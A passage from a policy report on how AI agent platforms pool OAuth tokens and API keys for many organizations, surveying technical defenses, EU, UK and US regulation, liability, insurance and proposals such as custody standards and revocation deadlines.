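Few of the applications that agents use require sender-constrained tokens. WorkOS names Bluesky, a social network whose protocol requires DPoP on every authorized request, and FAPI 2.0, an open banking security standard that requires either DPoP or mutual TLS. In both cases, one set of rules covers every participant. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026) find that the main agent protocols leave such protections optional, so an agent cannot assume the other side supports them. Salesforce evidently did not require sender-constrained tokens for Drift's and Gainsight's connections, because the stolen tokens worked from the thieves' computers.

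Support for sender-constrained tokens from four or five large applications would cover much of what thieves have wanted so far. GitHub accounted for nearly all of Composio's confirmed leaked connections, and the thieves in the Drift, Gainsight and Klue breaches were mostly after Salesforce data. The usual objection, that every application would have to support the tokens, therefore overstates the difficulty, even for a platform such as Composio that connects to more than a thousand. Thieves would probably turn to other applications once the large ones became harder to use.

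After its breach, Composio promised customer-held keys, platform keys visible to customers only at creation, and allowlists for those keys. It says it has delivered all three. O'Leary reported in September 2026 that the customer-held keys had shipped, but customers must ask Composio to set them up, and the company has not said how many have. Judging by the two editions of its security documentation, Composio used to encrypt its stored platform keys, which let it recover them, and now stores only hashes.

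Brokered access is spreading faster. The Model Context Protocol project announced in June 2026 that its extension for brokered access was stable, with support from Claude, the code editor Visual Studio Code and seven services, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma. Anthropic made the feature generally available to Claude's business customers on August 24, adding Datadog, Notion and Slack. Neither announcement lists Gmail, GitHub or Salesforce. WorkOS, which sells software that supports the feature, quotes an engineer at Ramp, a finance company, who reports setting up 2,000 employees this way. WorkOS also notes that Okta was the only identity provider supported at launch. The grant was still a working-group draft at the IETF in October.

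Salesforce and Google mainly offer controls over which apps employees may connect. In September 2025 Salesforce began blocking most users from authorizing connected apps that their administrator had not installed. This makes it harder to trick an employee into approving a thief's app, but it would not have stopped the thefts at Drift, Gainsight or Klue, whose products customers had chosen to connect. Google lets a company's administrators restrict which outside apps can access employees' accounts, though Vercel's settings had not blocked Context.ai. Vercel has since begun treating new environment variables as sensitive by default, so nobody can read them back.

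### Moving the concentration to identity providers

If identity providers approve every agent's access, many organizations will depend on the same few providers. Okta (2026) describes itself as "the governance layer" for Claude's connections to other applications. Okta would not hold the application tokens, but it would sign the grants that produce them, much like the supplier with one app credential for all tenants and no token store. Anyone who could sign grants as the identity provider could get access to any application that trusted it.

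The reach of such a breach would depend partly on whether each customer had its own signing key. WorkOS warns that applications must keep a list of trusted identity providers for each customer and reject grants from any other provider, even if the signature is genuine. Otherwise, a grant from one company's provider might give access to another company's account.

Identity providers have had breaches too. In 2023 an intruder in Okta's customer-support system stole login sessions from files that customers had uploaded and used them to get into five customers' accounts. The hardware-key design would not solve this problem, because Ganesan excludes a compromised identity provider from the threats it is meant to withstand.

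Brokering adds less danger than it first appears to, because companies already trust these providers with employee logins. A thief who controlled Acme's identity provider could probably sign in to Acme's applications today. Brokering mostly makes the theft easier to automate, since the thief doesn't have to go through a login page for each application. It also removes many long-lived tokens from small suppliers that may be much less able to protect them. That seems a good trade if the company's identity provider and the AI company storing its refresh tokens are both well defended.

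A company that doesn't want to depend on Okta can run its own identity provider. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a version of the extension built on Keycloak, an open-source identity server. Self-hosting removes the shared supplier, but the company must then maintain the server that controls access to all its other applications. A company that installs updates as slowly as the median n8n operator in Censys' scan would probably be safer with Okta.

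## Law, liability and proposals to limit aggregation

Most designs that limit a breach are voluntary, but a legislature could require them. So far legislators have mostly regulated how suppliers manage risk and report incidents. The main EU, UK and US laws that apply to agent middleware do not limit how many organizations' credentials one company may hold.

How far those laws apply to a platform depends on its size, location and customers. Suppose a private US company with 120 staff and about €20 million in annual revenue runs a platform. It stores its customers' tokens on its own servers and sells to software vendors in the US, the UK and the EU. Some of those vendors have banks as clients.

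### European Union

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU law that deals most directly with dependence on suppliers. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company that provides IT services to these firms counts as a third-party provider, but EU authorities directly oversee only the "critical" ones. DORA would affect the test platform mainly through the contracts that banks sign with their suppliers.

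The EU's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022) requires a bank choosing a supplier for a critical or important function to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, whether the bank already relies on it for other such functions, and the risks of long chains of subcontractors. These questions can reveal concentration but will often miss aggregation. For example, the calendar service in Opet's letter would be easy to replace but could still expose the bank's email.

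The test for critical suppliers has the same weakness. The European Commission's *Article 1 Assessment approach* (2024) requires a supplier to first meet all of a set of measurable criteria. The Commission's *Article 2 Systemic impact of ICT third-party service providers* (2024) includes among them the share of financial firms the supplier serves, counting only services that support critical or important functions. A tool that summarizes email probably supports no such function, so its maker could hold tokens for every bank in Europe and still not qualify as critical. Only suppliers that pass this step reach the second, in which, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, the authorities look at broader matters such as reliance on common subcontractors. The second step might identify a hidden platform like Composio if it had passed the first.

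In November 2025 the three EU financial authorities designated the first 19 critical IT suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities used the registers of IT contracts that financial firms must keep, and let each supplier respond before they decided. The list reproduced by PwC Legal includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Bloomberg and SAP, but no agent middleware.

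According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), an overseer can demand information from a designated supplier, inspect it and issue recommendations, with fines in some circumstances. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said they expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria for designation eventually, but gave no timetable. A supplier can also volunteer for designation under EU rules (EU, 2025), but it must show that it is critical, which the test platform could hardly do.

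NIS2, a broader EU cybersecurity directive, probably covers the test platform. Its scope includes cloud computing services with at least 50 staff, and a hosted token platform fits the definition of a cloud service reasonably well. A covered company must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. It must also tell customers who face a serious threat how they can respond, though there is no fixed deadline for doing so. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and many were late. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* still describes Ireland's legislation as expected in 2026.

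The Cyber Resilience Act covers products more than services. Since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities and security incidents on a tighter timeline (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*), and its main security requirements follow in December 2027. The Act would mostly not cover the test platform's hosted service, but it would cover a gateway that the company sold for customers to run on their own servers. It is therefore more relevant to flawed shared software than to pooled tokens.

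The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no size threshold, and it applies to the test platform directly or through its European customers' contracts. In the sales assistant example, Acme is the controller, which decides why and how to use people's data. The vendor is Acme's processor, and Composio is the vendor's sub-processor. The vendor needs Acme's permission to use Composio, must impose the same data-protection duties on it, and stays fully liable to Acme if Composio fails to meet them.

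After a breach, a processor must tell its customer "without undue delay". The controller has 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In Acme's case, the news has to pass through two companies before the 72 hours begin. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving controllers 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches.

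None of these four laws sets a deadline for cancelling stolen credentials.

### United Kingdom

The UK also designates critical suppliers to finance, and its list is shorter. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury named five companies on November 17, 2026, after naming four cloud providers in July. The Treasury expects the list to stay short. Regulators will oversee only the specific services whose failure could hit many financial firms at once, and the test platform is far from qualifying for designation.

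UK regulations from 2018 already cover medium and large cloud services, and may therefore cover the test platform. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not yet law, would extend them to managed service providers, data centers and designated critical suppliers. Its final Commons reading was on June 16, 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords are due to take the bill up again on December 7. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) expected the bill to take full effect by 2028, after consultation and further regulations.

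Companies covered by the bill would have 24 hours to send a first notice of an incident and 72 hours to send a full report. The rules would also apply to serious incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting service, as a token theft can. After sending the full report, a provider would have to identify and notify the customers likely to have been harmed. A provider that used all the time allowed could leave its customers uninformed for more than three days. Composio, by contrast, published its bulletin on the day of its breach.

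It isn't clear that the test platform would count as a managed service provider. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 9* (2026) records the minister, Kanishka Narayan, describing such providers as companies that perform an ongoing IT function for a client, such as a help desk. ConnectWise's customers fit that description better than an agent platform does.

### United States

No US federal law regulates credential platforms as such. Banks follow guidance on third-party risk that the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in June 2023. Under this guidance, a bank should examine a supplier before signing, write security duties into the contract and monitor the supplier afterward, and the bank remains responsible for the result. The test platform would encounter this guidance through a bank's questionnaire.

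A 2021 rule from the same regulators applies directly to some suppliers. A company that performs certain services for banks must notify those banks as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt the services for four hours or more. An email assistant is probably not one of those services. Token theft may not trigger the requirement either, because a thief can copy every token in a store without interrupting any service.

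Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 disclosure rule, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The test platform is private, so the rule applies only to its listed customers, who must also report material incidents on systems they use but do not own. Banking associations petitioned the commission in May 2025 to withdraw the requirement.

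Every state has a breach-notification law, and a company that holds data for others must generally tell the data's owner promptly about a breach. These laws list what counts as personal information, typically a name combined with something like a Social Security number. California's list also includes an email address together with a password that opens an account. It is doubtful that an OAuth token counts as a password, since the user neither chooses nor types it. If a thief used the token to read mail containing Social Security numbers, the law would apply to those numbers. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days.

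| Rule | Does it cover the test platform? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Through banks' contracts; direct oversight only if designated | In force; 19 suppliers designated |
| NIS2 | Probably, as a cloud service | In force; some national laws late |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only software that customers run themselves | Reporting duties in force; the rest from December 2027 |
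| GDPR | Yes, as a processor or sub-processor | In force |
| UK critical third parties | No | In force; nine suppliers designated |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Probably, if it counts as a cloud service | Not yet law |
| US bank guidance | Through banks' contracts | Issued in 2023 |
| SEC disclosure rule | No, but its listed customers are covered | Adopted in 2023 |
| US state breach laws | Yes, though a stolen token alone may not trigger them | In force |

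### Who has paid so far

In September 2025, after that summer's thefts of customer records, plaintiffs filed more than a dozen proposed class actions against Salesforce in federal court in California. Many of the suits concerned a campaign, separate from the Drift breach, in which callers tricked employees into approving a malicious app. A claim against Salesforce over Drift is difficult because Google's investigators found no weakness in Salesforce's core platform. The Klue and Composio breaches have led to no widely reported lawsuits. Their direct victims were mostly businesses with contracts, and disputes between businesses often end in private settlement or arbitration.

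In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to copy data from many customers of Snowflake, a data-storage service, and a federal panel gathered the resulting lawsuits in Montana. AT&T, one of those customers, agreed in 2025 to pay $177 million to settle claims over two breaches, including that one. The case suggests that people sue the company they know, which then has to try to recover the money from its supplier.

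A customer's contract with a middleware platform usually limits what the customer can recover after a breach. Online software providers commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months, sometimes with a higher cap for data breaches. Suppose a platform has 1,000 customers paying $20,000 a year each, and a breach costs each of them $100,000. With a cap of one year's fees, the platform would owe them at most $20 million of their $100 million loss. An organization that uses the platform only through a vendor, and has no contract with the platform itself, would have to claim against the vendor.

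Insurance doesn't fully cover these losses, because liability policies commonly treat all claims that arise from one event as a single claim with a single limit. With a $10 million policy, the platform would have to pay the other $10 million itself, about half a year's revenue. The customers would turn to their own insurers for the remaining $80 million, and those insurers would receive a thousand claims at once.

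Insurers have prepared for this risk mostly by limiting their exposure. In 2021 Chubb introduced separate limits and deductibles for "widespread events", including attacks through shared software. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The ConnectWise intrusions did far less damage than that, but Microsoft attributed them to a group aligned with the Chinese state, which might lead to a dispute under a more broadly worded exclusion. Some insurers also pass the risk to investors. Beazley's first cyber catastrophe bond, in January 2023, provided $45 million of cover if claims from one event exceeded $300 million.

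### Open banking as a precedent

Banks and regulators have already dealt with one industry that pooled other people's logins. Apps that showed customers all their bank accounts in one place used to ask for each online-banking password, log in as the customer and copy the pages, a practice called screen scraping. The companies behind these apps therefore held large stores of working bank passwords.

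The EU's revised payment services directive, PSD2, brought third-party companies that access customers' bank accounts under supervision from January 2018. A company that only reads accounts must register with a financial regulator, and one that starts payments needs a license. Both need professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. In return, banks must give these companies access to accounts without requiring a contract.

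Technical rules that followed in September 2019 require an account-reading company to identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate, and require customers to prove their identity again periodically, now generally every 180 days. A stolen token is therefore much less useful without the certificate, and forgotten connections eventually lapse. Gainsight's token from 2017 could not have lasted eight years under such a rule.

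PSD2 requires a customer's bank to promptly refund an unauthorized payment made through a licensed company. The bank can then recover the money from that company if it was at fault. PSD2 did not fully end password sharing. Some banks' systems still let a licensed company pass on the customer's login details, and the rules allow access through the customer's own login page when a bank's dedicated connection fails. EU legislators provisionally agreed on rules to replace PSD2 in November 2025.

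In October 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gives consumers a right to their financial data. The rule would have required banks to share this data for free through a dedicated connection. Companies receiving the data could have collected only what they needed for the service the customer requested, and would have needed fresh permission each year. Banks sued the day the rule came out, partly over security and liability. Under new leadership, the bureau asked the court to strike the rule down, then decided to rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred enforcement until the rewrite was finished. Meanwhile JPMorganChase negotiated agreements under which data companies pay it for access.

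PSD2, the EU's open banking law, is a useful but limited comparison for agent middleware. It covered a fairly standard set of data in one industry whose members already had regulators. An agent platform may connect to a thousand applications, most of which have no regulator that could require them to accept a certificate identifying the platform. Nobody can undo the copying of a mailbox the way a bank can refund a fraudulent payment. PSD2 also does not cap the number of accounts a licensed company can access, which may reach millions, although it makes that access harder to steal or misuse.

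### The argument for a legal limit

The case for limiting aggregation by law rests on four premises:

1. Platforms do not bear the full loss when they fail.
2. Customers cannot see how a platform keeps their credentials.
3. A limit would reduce the worst losses by more than it raised ordinary ones.
4. Regulators could enforce it.

Contract caps are strong evidence that platforms escape part of the loss, since the test platform would owe only a fifth of the harm it caused. The strongest objection is that a breached platform loses far more than the damages it pays. Mintlify stopped using Composio, and Zeabur announced that it would shut down after its second incident. But a company worth $60 million can't lose more than $60 million, so it has no financial reason to guard against the other $40 million of a $100 million loss. Its incentive to prevent a breach weakens as the pool of credentials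 grows relative to the company's value.

The breaches support the claim that customers cannot see inside these platforms. Intruders found a monitoring agent at Composio and an old system at OpenCode, and Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai. Industry replies that large customers can demand audits, and that the audits are improving. JPMorganChase criticizes reviews that show a supplier's security only at one moment, and wants continuous evidence that software can check. That would help a bank much more than a twenty-person firm. Still, the industry's objection has force, because if ignorance is the problem, a law could require platforms to publish how many credentials they hold, how long they keep them and how many they can cancel themselves. Such a law would cost much less than a limit on aggregation.

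The premise about worst losses is weakest when "limit" means a cap on customers. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms would each lose $100,000 in a breach, and one well-defended platform has a 0.5% yearly chance of exposing them all. If the firms were split among ten platforms of 100 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a breach, the largest loss from one break-in would fall from $100 million to $10 million, but the expected loss would double from $0.5 million to $1 million a year. The split would lower the expected loss only if a mass breach cost each victim more than twice as much as a smaller one. If all ten platforms ran the same flawed software, the worst-case loss might not fall either.

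Limiting what one break-in can reach avoids much of this trade-off. A platform that isolated its tenants from each other could keep its specialist staff and still lose only one customer's tokens at a time. Customers would pay for the isolation, but no one would have to move to a weaker supplier.

Enforcement looks difficult because regulators would have to count credentials at companies that may be abroad and that end users may never have heard of. Even for the largest suppliers, Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control EU authorities will have over American cloud providers. But Google and Salesforce can already see how many accounts have approved each outside app, and Google requires yearly assessments of some apps. A regulator could require a handful of large application owners like these to report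 their counts. This method would miss API keys that users paste in by hand, and it would give Google and Salesforce more power over their competitors.

### A cap on size

In the UK, a group of MPs including Sir Gavin Williamson proposed an amendment to cap the number of customers a managed service provider could serve in one sector. The cap, called a "critical risk threshold", was the number at which an incident would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Providers already above it would have had to shed customers, ending contracts where they had the right to. Ben Spencer, the opposition's spokesperson, sympathized with the aim but had many reservations, including interference with customers' choice. He also cited witnesses' evidence of a shortage of cybersecurity specialists, which he said would make it unwise to limit access to the firms that employ them.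 The committee passed the clause without the cap on February 5, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026).

EU legislators had already considered limiting aggregation. They wrote in DORA's preamble that "rigid caps or strict limitations" might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract, and that strict limits are not appropriate "at this stage", which leaves room to reconsider them later.

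The British cap would probably not have affected Drift, because the theft's victims were in many sectors and all of them could keep operating. In the same debate, Alison Griffiths, another Conservative MP, suggested a better target, arguing that the risk comes from privileged access and dependency across customers as well as from size. Nobody prominent has proposed a cap on the number of credentials that agent middleware may hold.

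### Designation as a critical supplier

JPMorganChase wants regulators to oversee critical suppliers directly, as the EU and UK already do in finance. Choosing the right suppliers is one difficulty. A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?* observes that some of the most disruptive recent incidents in the financial sector involved companies missing from the EU's first list of critical suppliers. An outage at Cloudflare, which is not on the list, took many websites offline on the day the authorities published it. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) suggests that overseers may reach such companies by examining how designated suppliers choose their subcontractors. That would work for a company that supplies Microsoft or SAP, but not for a platform that supplies a small sales assistant.

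Regulators also have reason to focus mainly on outages. The EU's first annual review of incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act found that third parties caused a third of ICT failures (Walker, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, 2026). According to European Central Bank figures reported in EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026), about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks originated with a supplier, and relatively few major incidents were malicious. On those numbers, an overseer with limited staff should spend most of its time keeping services running. Token theft is rarer and different in kind, and supervision built around continuity may do little to prevent it.

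The UK bill would let regulators outside finance designate a supplier of any size as critical if its failure could seriously disrupt essential services. Narayan, the minister, called this "a very high bar" and said the bill would cover only about 11% of managed service providers but 97.6% of the sector's revenue. A provider's revenue is a poor guide to how much access it stores, as Context.ai's small, half-retired product showed.

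Members of the Lords have proposed regulating more suppliers. Baroness Kidron's amendment, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would cover providers that fall below the size threshold but pose a risk out of proportion to their size. Another, from Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones in the UK Parliament's *Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee*, would let regulators designate a supplier that serves an essential operator "through one or more intermediaries". Neither amendment mentions agent middleware, but together they describe it fairly well.

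### Custody standards

Financial regulators have long required brokers to keep clients' assets separate from the firm's own assets and debts. A custody standard for credentials would apply the same principle to tokens, perhaps by requiring separate keys for each customer, a maximum age for unused tokens and hardware protection for app credentials. The requirements could become stricter as a platform held more credentials, so that a startup with fifty customers would pay less to comply than a company with fifty thousand.

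In his letter for JPMorganChase, Opet asked suppliers for several of these protections as a customer, but no one is known to advocate a statutory custody standard for delegated credentials. The closest existing law is the certificate requirement in open banking.

The standard objection to technical rules is that they become outdated. A statute that had named one method of binding tokens in 2020 would look odd today. Legislators can avoid this by specifying a result, such as a maximum share of customers that one break-in may expose, and letting the platform choose the method. However, a result is harder to inspect than a method. Composio could not establish the full extent of its own exposure after the breach, so an inspector would struggle to verify a promised limit beforehand.

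### A duty to revoke and notify within set hours

Deadlines for notifying customers are the option closest to becoming law, through the UK bill. A deadline for revoking stolen tokens would be a logical addition, but it has no known advocate.

A 24-hour rule helps more in the later stages of a theft than at the start. It would have come too late to stop the first test of the stolen AI keys that Wiz followed, but it could have prevented the heavy use of one of them days later.

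A rule that forced platforms to cancel all credentials quickly would cause outages like the one that followed Composio's deletion of old keys. It would work better if it applied only to credentials known or reasonably suspected to have leaked, and if applications were required to accept cancellation requests. Composio could not count on applications to accept them after its breach.

Recipients may distrust fast notices, because a real warning to change a password looks much like a fraudulent one. Business Quarter cites a survey in which 46% of 1,000 British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer, which commissioned the survey, sells email software, but its advice to agree on a trusted channel before anything goes wrong is sensible, and a law could require it at little cost.

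### Stricter liability

The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making software companies liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, while protecting those that followed secure development practices. Congress did not pass such a law before that administration ended.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further on paper. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and does not require victims to prove fault. But only individuals can claim, so Acme could not use it against a platform that lost its tokens. The losses it covers include the destruction or corruption of private data, but not the copying of a company's email.

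A liability rule for credential platforms would have to cover business losses and override liability caps in contracts. It would also need compulsory insurance, as PSD2 requires of companies that read payment account data, because a bankrupt platform could not pay claims. Insurers may be reluctant to sell that cover, so requiring a policy with a fixed limit is more realistic than requiring full compensation. A limited policy would still give insurers a reason to inspect platforms before a breach, which most customers cannot do themselves.

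| Option | Who proposes it | Likely effect on a theft like Drift's | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on size | Sir Gavin Williamson and other MPs, for managed service providers | Little, if the cap counts customers by sector | Moves customers to platforms that may be weaker |
| Designation as critical | JPMorganChase; in force for EU and UK finance | None, because Drift would not have qualified | Looks for large suppliers and interrupted services |
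| Custody standards | No known advocate of a statute for delegated credentials | Could have made the stolen tokens useless elsewhere | Needs applications to cooperate, and is hard to inspect |
| Revoke and notify within hours | UK government, for notification; no known advocate for revocation | Less misuse after the first days | Too slow to stop the first export |
| Stricter liability | Biden administration, for software generally | Victims recover more, and suppliers take more care | Exceeds what a small platform or its insurer can pay |

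Custody standards and a revocation duty would address how the 2025 and 2026 thefts happened, and both could start with large applications instead of thousands of platforms. If Salesforce, Google and GitHub had to refuse long-unused tokens and honor every cancellation request, platforms of every size would become safer, including those unknown to regulators. The application companies could fairly object to bearing the cost when they did not lose the tokens.
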